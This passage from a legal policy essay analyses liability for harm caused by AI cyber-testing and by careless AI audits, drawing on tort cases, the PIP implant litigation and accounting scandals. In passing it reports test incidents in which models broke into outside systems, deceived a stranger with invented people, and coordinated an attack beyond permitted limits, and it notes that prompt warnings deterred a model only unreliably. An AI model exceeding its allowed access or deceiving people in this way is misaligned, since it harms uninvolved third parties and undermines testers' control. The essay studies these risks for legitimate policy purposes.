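| Joint liability, and the developer has indemnified the contractor | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |

California applies joint liability to financial losses like this one. The victim could collect the whole $500,000 from the developer, which would then have to recover the contractor's part. The two solvent companies would share the hosting firm's part in proportion to their own fault. In a state such as Arizona, which has mostly abolished joint liability, the victim would lose the $100,000 that the hosting firm could not pay.

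Joint liability suits AI testing because the outsider had no say in whom the developer hired, while the developer could have checked the contractor's work or asked for proof of insurance. A liability cap in the testing contract might limit what the developer recovers from the contractor.

If a developer isolates a test well and the model escapes through a flaw that nobody knew about, perhaps no one was negligent, and an outsider who is harmed gets nothing, even under joint liability. Courts make people who do blasting and a few other very dangerous activities pay for the damage they cause, even if they took every reasonable precaution. A court could apply the same rule to tests of AI models built to attack computers. This would be fair to outsiders, who gain no more from the test than anyone else, but it would extend the law considerably.

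### If a government runs the test

AISI belongs to a British government department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). Until 1947, nobody could sue the British government for its employees' negligence. The Crown Proceedings Act of that year made it liable for their wrongs in much the same way as a private employer. If AISI's agents deleted an outsider's records, the outsider could therefore sue the department.

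British police are in a similar position. In 2008, two officers trying to arrest a suspected drug dealer on a street in Huddersfield fell on Elizabeth Robinson, a 76-year-old passer-by. The UK Supreme Court held in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018) that the police have no special protection when their own carelessness injures someone, and that they were liable to Robinson.

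The government keeps some advantages over a private tester. An English court cannot issue an injunction against the Crown in an ordinary civil claim, so nobody could use such a claim to get the kind of order that LASST wants against OpenAI. If a government test in London damaged an American's computer, the victim would also probably have to sue in Britain. In *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2017), a US federal appeals court refused to hear a claim from a man in Maryland who said that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware. Foreign governments are generally immune from such suits unless the whole wrong took place in the United States, and part of this one had happened abroad.

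The rules are harsher for outsiders if American officials run the test. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for an employee's negligence if a private person would be liable for the same conduct. The victim must first file a claim with the agency within two years, and cannot have a jury or win punitive damages. If the injury happens in another country, the victim gets nothing under the Act. The U.S. Supreme Court applied that rule in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), after American drug agents arranged for a group of Mexicans to seize a doctor in Mexico and bring him to Texas.

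The Act's most important limit is the discretionary-function exception, which protects choices based on public policy. Under *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a court asks whether a rule required the employee to take a specific action. An employee who broke such a rule had no discretion, so the exception doesn't apply. If the employee did have a choice, the exception protects the government when that kind of choice involves weighing social, economic or political goals.

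This produces a strange result for AI tests. If a federal employee forgot to close the internet connection, the outsider would have a good chance of winning a lawsuit. But AISI opened the connection on purpose because it thought realistic results were worth the risk. An American agency that did the same would probably win by arguing that it had made a policy choice. The exception applies even if the official used the discretion badly.

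| Who runs the test | Connection left open by mistake | Connection opened after weighing the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Private company | Outsider can sue for negligence | Outsider can sue for negligence |
| British department | Outsider can sue the department | Outsider can sue, though the court may hesitate to question a policy choice |
| US agency, using its own staff | Outsider can probably sue the United States | Exception probably blocks the claim |

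The exception also discourages clear safety rules. An agency that ordered its staff to isolate every test would lose its protection if someone disobeyed, but it might keep that protection if it had only told them to "use good judgment."

Under the Westfall Act of 1988, a person injured by a federal employee's negligence at work can sue only the United States. The employee remains immune even if the discretionary-function exception defeats the claim against the government. A British civil servant can be sued personally, although the department would normally pay.

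The Federal Tort Claims Act does not cover independent contractors, so it would not protect a private company that tests models for a federal agency. The qualified immunity that protected Steve Filarsky would not help the company against an ordinary negligence claim. Its best hope would be the *Yearsley* defence, which applies only if the agency authorised the act that caused the damage.

### Should it matter who ran the test?

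Legal immunity can reasonably protect an individual tester from lawsuits by outsiders whom a test harms. A government researcher earns a salary, cannot raise prices to pay for insurance, and may have to run tests that private firms would turn down. Protecting that researcher from personal bankruptcy costs the victim little if the government pays instead, as American cities do for their police officers.

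An outsider harmed by a test suffers the same loss whether the government or a private auditor ran it. The usual argument for giving the government extra protection is that judges should not second-guess public policy. That is a good reason to stop courts from deciding whether an agency should test dangerous models at all, but a much weaker reason to make a shipping company pay for the agency's decision. If the public benefits from the test, taxpayers can bear the cost far more easily than the one business whose database the model happened to reach.

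The British approach is therefore better for this kind of harm. Congress could copy it by allowing claims over damage that federal AI tests do to outsiders, even when officials deliberately accepted the risk. It could cap the payments if it feared the total would be enormous.

### Would testers become too timid?

The case against liability is that testers would stop running the tests that matter most. AISI's test showed that a model would invent people to deceive a stranger, which the institute had never seen before. A tester who feared liability might have run a safer test and learned less.

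Open internet access is also much riskier than a careful tester might expect. Anthropic's July review found six runs among 141,006 in which a model broke into outside systems, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unauthorised actions in one run in 12. The tests differed in other ways, and nobody found lasting damage from AISI's, but the gap is very large. Suppose one in ten of these runs cost an outsider $500,000. The average cost would be about $2 per run at Anthropic's rate and $4,100 at AISI's. A tester who had to pay this cost could still give a model internet access when the results were worth it, but would have a reason not to do so by default.

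Developers have already adopted many of the precautions that liability would encourage. After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models. It restarted them after asking its partners to block internet access by default, check the isolation before every test and monitor each run live. AISI has also decided that staff must justify internet access each time. These precautions have not stopped either organisation from running cyber tests.

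One of the easier precautions is to check that each task in a test has a solution, which would remove one reason for a model to look for answers elsewhere. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Live monitoring is also promising, since OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack.

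Written instructions are less reliable. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were off limits, the model stopped immediately in 90 percent of replays if the reminder came last, but in only 40 percent if it came three steps earlier. Anthropic also found that only unambiguous evidence that the outside systems were real deterred the model. A tester who relied on a warning in the prompt would now struggle to convince a jury that the warning was enough.

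Liability could discourage testers from disclosing harm more than it discourages them from testing. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had gone public, and it found victims who had noticed nothing. A tester that expected every disclosure to bring a lawsuit might not search as hard. Most American data breach laws would not help, because they require a company to report thefts from its own systems, and it can't report a theft it doesn't know about. A better rule would require the tester to notify every outsider its model had reached, with heavy penalties for hiding an incident. A tester that disclosed an incident promptly could avoid the penalties but would still have to pay for the damage.

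Testers could also warn some outsiders in advance. The Iowa courts did not tell the sheriff about their test because they wanted to see how their security worked on an ordinary night. An AI test examines the model, so telling GitHub or the Python library about it beforehand would affect the results very little. Their security teams would then know whom to call when a strange account appeared.

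## When an audit misses a danger

The bail trade offers little guidance on cases where an auditor approves a model that later hurts someone. A bounty hunter who fails to find a fugitive goes unpaid and is seldom sued, but a model that an auditor wrongly approves can injure people who have never heard of the auditor.

Accountants and product certifiers are better comparisons for AI auditors. Their clients also pay them to check work that matters to strangers, and courts have spent about a century deciding what they owe those strangers.

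### The accountants who missed a $700,000 entry

Fred Stern & Co. imported rubber into New York and depended on borrowed money. In February 1924 its accountants, Touche, Niven & Co., certified a balance sheet that showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, but the company was insolvent. An employee had written a fictitious $706,843 into the ledger by hand, and the 17 invoices meant to support it had no shipping numbers.

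The accountants gave Stern 32 certified copies of its balance sheet. They knew that Stern would show the copies to lenders, but they didn't know which lenders. Ultramares, a finance company, asked Stern for a certified balance sheet, received one of the copies and made Stern a series of loans. Stern went bankrupt the following January, and a jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 against the accountants.

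New York's highest court threw out the award. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, Chief Judge Cardozo (1931) agreed that a jury could find the audit careless. But he wrote that if accountants owed a duty of care to every lender, one blunder could leave them owing sums that nobody could predict, for an unknown length of time, to "an indeterminate class" of people. The court held that they owed care to their client and only honesty to everyone else. It let Ultramares go to trial on its separate claim for fraud, which in Cardozo's view included pretending to know something.

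Cardozo contrasted the case with one in which a seller of beans had asked public weighers to weigh a shipment and give the buyer a copy of the result. They got the weight wrong, the buyer overpaid, and the court made the weighers cover the difference. The purpose of their work was to inform that particular buyer, whereas Stern could show its balance sheet to anyone.

### Section 552

Many American courts have since adopted a rule that falls between those two cases, section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. It covers professionals who carelessly give false information to guide other people's business decisions. Someone who reasonably relies on the information and loses money can sue for the loss, but only if they belong to a limited group that the professional meant to inform, or knew the client would inform. The loss must also come from the kind of transaction the professional had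 in mind.

Suppose a hospital group won't buy an AI system without an audit, and the auditor knows this when it writes its report. If the report is careless and the hospitals spend $3 million replacing a faulty system, they have a good claim under section 552. A bank that downloads the public summary a year later probably has none. A patient injured by the system has no claim under that section either, because the patient never relied on the report. The patient would have to sue under section 324A, which covers careless services that lead to physical harm.

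Under an exception in Section 552, anyone with a public duty to provide information can owe care to everyone the duty is meant to protect. A victim might argue that the exception covers audits required by law. That would be difficult to argue in Illinois, where the developer has the legal duty to arrange an audit.

Cardozo's fear applies even more strongly to AI auditors, because a model can affect far more people than a balance sheet can. But a lender can protect itself by asking for collateral, charging more interest or paying for its own audit, while someone whose hospital loses power in an AI-assisted cyberattack has none of these options. The size of the potential damages is a reason to limit what an auditor pays, but a poor reason to deny bystanders any claim.

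### What an auditor 10 percent at fault would pay

By the 1990s, accounting firms were complaining that investors sued them mainly because the firms still had money after their clients had collapsed. Congress responded with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, under which a defendant who knowingly breaks federal securities law can still owe the investors' whole loss. Other defendants owe a share that matches their fault, plus a limited extra amount if another defendant cannot pay. Most federal securities fraud claims require at least recklessness, so this limit often protects defendants who were worse than careless.

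The Act does not cover AI accidents, but a legislature could copy its rule. Suppose an auditor wrongly passes a model, outsiders lose $100 million, and a jury puts 90 percent of the fault on the developer and 10 percent on the auditor. The table leaves out the Act's special protection for small investors.

| Rule | Auditor's final cost if the developer can pay | What the auditor owes if the developer is bankrupt |
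|---|---|---|
| Joint liability | $10 million | $100 million |
| The 1995 Act's rule | $10 million | $15 million |
| Strictly proportionate liability | $10 million | $10 million |

Under the 1995 rule, the auditor pays its own $10 million and up to half as much again towards the developer's unpaid share.

Moving from joint liability to the 1995 rule would cost victims the most when the auditor is rich. A specialist firm with $20 million in assets and insurance cannot pay more than that under any rule, so the change would cost victims $5 million. If the auditor were a global accounting firm that could pay in full, it would cost them $85 million.

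### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

Product certifiers face the same problem when a manufacturer goes bankrupt. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold almost a million breast implants between 2001 and 2010, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. From late 2002, PIP filled many of them with an undeclared silicone gel. About 30,000 women in France were affected, and more than 18,000 of them had implants removed.

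European law required an outside body to check PIP's quality system and the implants' design file. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. TÜV visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never had an implant tested. PIP's staff hid the undeclared gel before the auditors arrived.

A French regulator's inspection exposed the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. PIP's insurance was capped at €3 million, so women sought compensation from the certifier.

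One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received her implants in Germany and sued TÜV there for €40,000. The German courts asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, what a certifier has to do. In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), case C-219/15, the court held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But certifiers had to stay alert, and to take all necessary steps if evidence suggested that a device might break the rules.

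The judges also held that the certifier's role was to protect patients, but that whether patients could sue depended on national law. The EU directive required certifiers to carry liability insurance, but the judges held that this did not by itself entitle patients to compensation. A legislature that makes AI auditors buy insurance should therefore also specify who can claim on it.

German courts rejected every claim against TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports more than 240 German decisions in the company's favour and says that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also dismissed claims.

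French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was at fault. A court in Toulon first ordered TÜV to pay €3,400 each to about 1,700 women while experts assessed their injuries, and TÜV paid €5.8 million. In 2015 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found TÜV had done nothing wrong, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. France's highest civil court ordered a new trial in 2018, and in 2021 appeal courts in Aix and Paris found TÜV at fault.

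PIP's purchasing records showed that it bought none of the approved gel in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together. PIP had not falsified these records, and TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department. In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, upheld the finding that this was an obvious anomaly and justified a surprise visit, which would have exposed the fraud. TÜV could also have asked the gel's only approved supplier how much it had delivered.

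The same ruling cancelled the order that TÜV pay damages. The Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants certified since April 2001, although the fraud did not begin until late 2002 and TÜV should have caught it in November 2004. The Cour de cassation sent that part of the case to an appeal court in Lyon.

TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) argues that TÜV's job was to check PIP's procedures, not the finished implants, and that PIP deceived TÜV along with everyone else. French criminal courts convicted PIP's managers of defrauding TÜV. TÜV's argument is a good defense against the charge that it should have tested implants, but a weak one when the charge concerns records that PIP left accurate.

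The litigation continued, and in January and June 2024 the Cour de cassation ruled that the certifier could be liable because it should have carried out surprise or evidence-led inspections, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

Even modest awards can add up to a large bill. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that the Aix court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each. At that rate, 10,000 successful claimants would cost about €166 million. A small AI evaluator could not survive that, though TÜV could, since TÜV Rheinland's *Today for Tomorrow* puts the company's 2025 operating profit at €242 million.

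The French approach also gives AI auditors a reason to examine fewer records. Suppose a developer's bills show that it used ten times as much computing power as its declared training runs needed. An auditor who had the bills and ignored them would be in much the same position as TÜV, but one who never asked for them would have an excuse. The law should therefore require auditors to examine certain records, and let victims cite a failure to do so.

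### Whether liability makes auditors better

The PIP cases cannot show whether the threat of lawsuits improves audits. Studies of accountants are better evidence, and most find that liability makes auditors more cautious and raises their fees.

Ramgopal Venkataraman, Joseph Weber and Michael Willenborg (2008) compared audits of the same American companies before and after they first sold shares to the public. Auditors face greater legal risk over a share offering because investors do not have to prove that the auditor was careless. Under this stricter rule, the companies' accounts were more conservative and the auditors' fees were higher. Some of the increase in fees may have paid for work that any share offering requires.

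Differences between American states suggest the same thing. Divya Anantharaman, Jeffrey Pittman and Nader Wans (2016) found that auditors of companies in financial trouble were more likely to warn of possible failure in states where outsiders could sue auditors more easily.

Marshall Geiger and K. Raghunandan (2001) studied the 1995 Act by checking the last audit reports of several hundred companies that went bankrupt. Auditors were less likely to have given a warning after the Act reduced their liability. The economy was also booming in the late 1990s, which may have made troubled companies look safer, although the study adjusted for the companies' finances.

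Unnecessary warnings can do harm. An accountant who fears lawsuits can warn about companies that would have survived, and the warning itself can frighten away lenders. An AI auditor under similar pressure might fail models that are safe.

British evidence suggests that some protection from liability does little damage. Clive Lennox and Bing Li (2012) studied audit firms that became limited liability partnerships, which protect partners' personal assets from claims over a colleague's mistakes. They found no evidence that audits got worse or cheaper. The firms could still lose their own money, so the result is much stronger support for protecting individual auditors' homes and savings than for making a whole firm immune.

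Ananda Seetharaman, Ferdinand Gul and Stephen Lynn (2002) found that British auditors charged more when a client sold securities in the United States, but not when it sold them in other foreign markets with milder liability rules. The auditors were apparently charging for the risk of American lawsuits.

Liability can also drive firms out of business. Laventhol & Horwath, then the seventh-largest American accounting firm, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 while facing more than 100 lawsuits. But losing firms doesn't always hurt quality. More than 600 small auditors stopped auditing American public companies after Congress introduced inspections of audit firms in 2002. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that the firms that left had generally done worse work than the ones that replaced them. Inspections rather than liability drove that change, though, and accounting had enough firms to absorb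 the loss, while AI auditing has only a handful.

### What happened where the law capped liability

Germany has long capped what a careless auditor owes its client. Until 2021, the limit for an audit of a listed company was €4 million. That limit still applied in 2020, when Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about ten years.

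Germany's parliament raised the limit on auditors' liability to €16 million for ordinary negligence in audits of listed companies and removed it for gross negligence, which means falling far below reasonable care. In 2023 the country's audit regulator also fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed and other public-interest companies.

The Wirecard scandal alone cannot prove that Germany's old €4 million liability cap made auditors careless, since Enron deceived investors in the United States, which had no such cap. Still, €4 million was tiny compared with Wirecard's losses, and German lawmakers decided it was too low. They kept a cap for honest mistakes.

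In 2008 the European Commission recommended that member states limit auditors' liability, partly because it feared that one huge judgment could destroy one of the four firms that audit most large companies. The recommended limit did not cover auditors who deliberately broke their duties. This problem would be worse in AI auditing if the law required audits and only two or three firms were qualified to do them.

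### Arthur Andersen

Four large accounting firms remain because a fifth, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002. Andersen had employed about 85,000 people. It audited Enron, which paid it $52 million in 2000 for auditing and other services. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice after its staff shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted it in June 2002. Many clients had already left, and the conviction ended its work for public companies. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005.

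Andersen was destroyed by a criminal case and the loss of its reputation before investors' lawsuits could destroy it. So auditors have something to fear even without civil liability, as supporters of licensed AI verifiers say. But Andersen had one of the most valuable reputations in accounting, and that did not stop its Enron team from approving misleading accounts for a very profitable client. Criminal punishment was also poorly targeted, because most of the people who lost their jobs had never worked on Enron.

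### What carries over to AI

People harmed by a faulty financial audit can compare it with detailed professional standards, but AI auditing has no settled equivalent. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) asks how an auditor could decide whether a catastrophic risk is "unreasonable" when the bill does not say whether a 0.1 percent or a 0.01 percent chance is acceptable. That is a strong objection to holding auditors liable for close judgments. It is much weaker when an auditor ignores something obvious, as TÜV did, or skips tests it reported running. Courts can recognise those failures before the profession agrees on its other standards.

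AI systems also change after an audit. A balance sheet describes a company on one date, but a developer can update a model, remove a safeguard or connect new tools the day after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change.

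Liability should follow the same limits. An auditor that tested version 3 without internet access should not have to pay for harm version 4 causes online, unless the auditor agreed to keep monitoring the system. The Cour de cassation similarly limited TÜV's liability by date, refusing to make it pay for implants made before the fraud began.

Causation will often be harder to prove against an AI auditor than it was in the PIP case. The French judges could clearly see how checking the records would have led to a surprise visit, and how that visit would have uncovered the hidden gel. People harmed by a danger that an AI auditor missed may be unable to show how a better audit would have found it.

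Suppose a careless audit missed a danger that a proper audit would have had a 40 percent chance of finding. If warned, the developer would have had a 50 percent chance of stopping the release. The auditor's carelessness therefore deprived the victims of a 20 percent chance of avoiding the harm. Courts usually require proof that a careful defendant would more likely than not have prevented the loss, so the victims would get nothing from the auditor. Some American states let patients recover damages for a lost chance of survival after a doctor's mistake. If courts extended that idea to AI audits, the victims of a $100 million loss could claim $20 million.

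This difficulty should reassure supporters of immunity, because many weak claims against auditors would fail under ordinary law. Auditors would still have to pay lawyers to defeat those claims. But the same difficulty also means that careless auditors have less to fear from liability than the size of an AI disaster would suggest.

Finally, the loss could far exceed what any auditor owns. This was already true of Laventhol & Horwath, so AI differs mainly in the scale of the harm and in who suffers it. Accounting failures usually cost investors and lenders money, while a missed danger in an AI model could kill people. American courts have also been most willing to let strangers sue over physical injury.

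### Between full liability and immunity

A legislature has three main ways to limit an auditor's liability without abolishing it, and it can combine them.

*A cap* limits the total damages an auditor can owe. A supporter of ordinary liability with insurance could accept a cap equal to the insurance an auditor must carry, because a small firm has little money beyond its policy. A supporter of immunity would like the protection from ruin but point out that a capped claim can still take years to defend. A supporter of conditional protection might offer the cap only to auditors who follow an approved standard and keep proper records.

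A low liability cap removes much of an auditor's reason to be careful. In the earlier example, an extra month of testing costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of missing a danger by half a percentage point. That testing saves the auditor and its insurer money only if a missed danger would cost them more than $40 million in total. A cap of €4 million, like Germany's old one, is far below that.

*Proportionate liability* protects an auditor from paying a bankrupt developer's share of the damages. Insurers should like it, because they could price an audit without predicting whether the developer will survive. Victims recover less when the developer is bankrupt, although the extra payment in the 1995 Act reduces their loss. Proportionate liability does not answer the argument for immunity, since an auditor responsible for 10 percent of a $1 billion loss would still owe $100 million. It neither strengthens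 nor weakens the argument for conditional protection, because an auditor's share already depends on how well it behaved.

*A gross-negligence threshold* lets victims sue only when the auditor fell far below reasonable care. This suits a profession without settled standards and comes closest to what a supporter of immunity wants. It would still be much fairer to victims than the FRONTIER Act, which would protect even a reckless verifier and block every claim over catastrophic damage to property. It also fits with conditional protection, since an auditor that followed agreed rules would rarely be grossly negligent. The insurance side objects that the auditor would not be liable for ordinary carelessness, so it could skip a cheap check that no rule mentioned.

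The best rule for missed dangers resembles Germany's current one, except that it protects victims rather than clients. A careless auditor would owe its proportionate share of the loss, up to the amount of insurance the law required. A grossly negligent or dishonest auditor would owe its share without a cap, and one that knowingly hid a danger could owe the whole loss.

Suppose an auditor must carry $50 million of insurance and is 10 percent at fault for a $1 billion loss. If the auditor made an honest but careless mistake, its insurer would pay $50 million and the auditor would probably survive. If the auditor recklessly skipped half its tests, it would owe $100 million and would probably fail. With $50 million at stake, the extra month of testing would also be worth $50,000 more than it cost, if the insurer noticed it and lowered the premium.

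If specialist firms cannot yet buy that much cover, the legislature would have to start with a lower amount or make the developer pay for the larger policy. If the developer pays, the insurer should be free to recover any payout from a dishonest auditor, and the developer should have no say in whether the policy continues after a bad report.
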